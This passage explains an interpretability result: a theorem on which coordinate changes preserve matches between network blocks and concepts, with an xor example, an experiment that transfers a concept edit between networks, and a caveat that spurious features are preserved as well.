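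They proved that the match survives any invertible change inside a block, and any reordering of the coordinates, as long as the researcher tracks which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other change breaks at least one possible match. For example, let x1 and x2 each be 0 or 1, and each stand for a concept. Replace them with y1 = x1 xor x2, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and y2 = x2. Setting x1 to 0, which used to mean putting a fixed value in one coordinate, now means copying y2 into y1. Computing the first concept now takes both y1 and y2, so the two concepts no longer have separate coordinates. The strange circuit for pairs differs from the ordinary algorithm in a similar way.

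The theorem gives a reason to change whole blocks rather than the individual coordinates inside them, which may differ from one training run to the next. By this standard, a rotation that mixes width with brightness would be harmful if each had its own block, but harmless if both belonged to one concept, such as the disc's appearance. In a small experiment with artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues changed a concept in one network, translated the change into the blocks of another, and got approximately the intended effect.

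However, the guarantee applies only after someone has established a match. It preserves every match built on the blocks, whether or not the network uses the concept, so the translation would preserve a parasite feature just as well as a genuine one.
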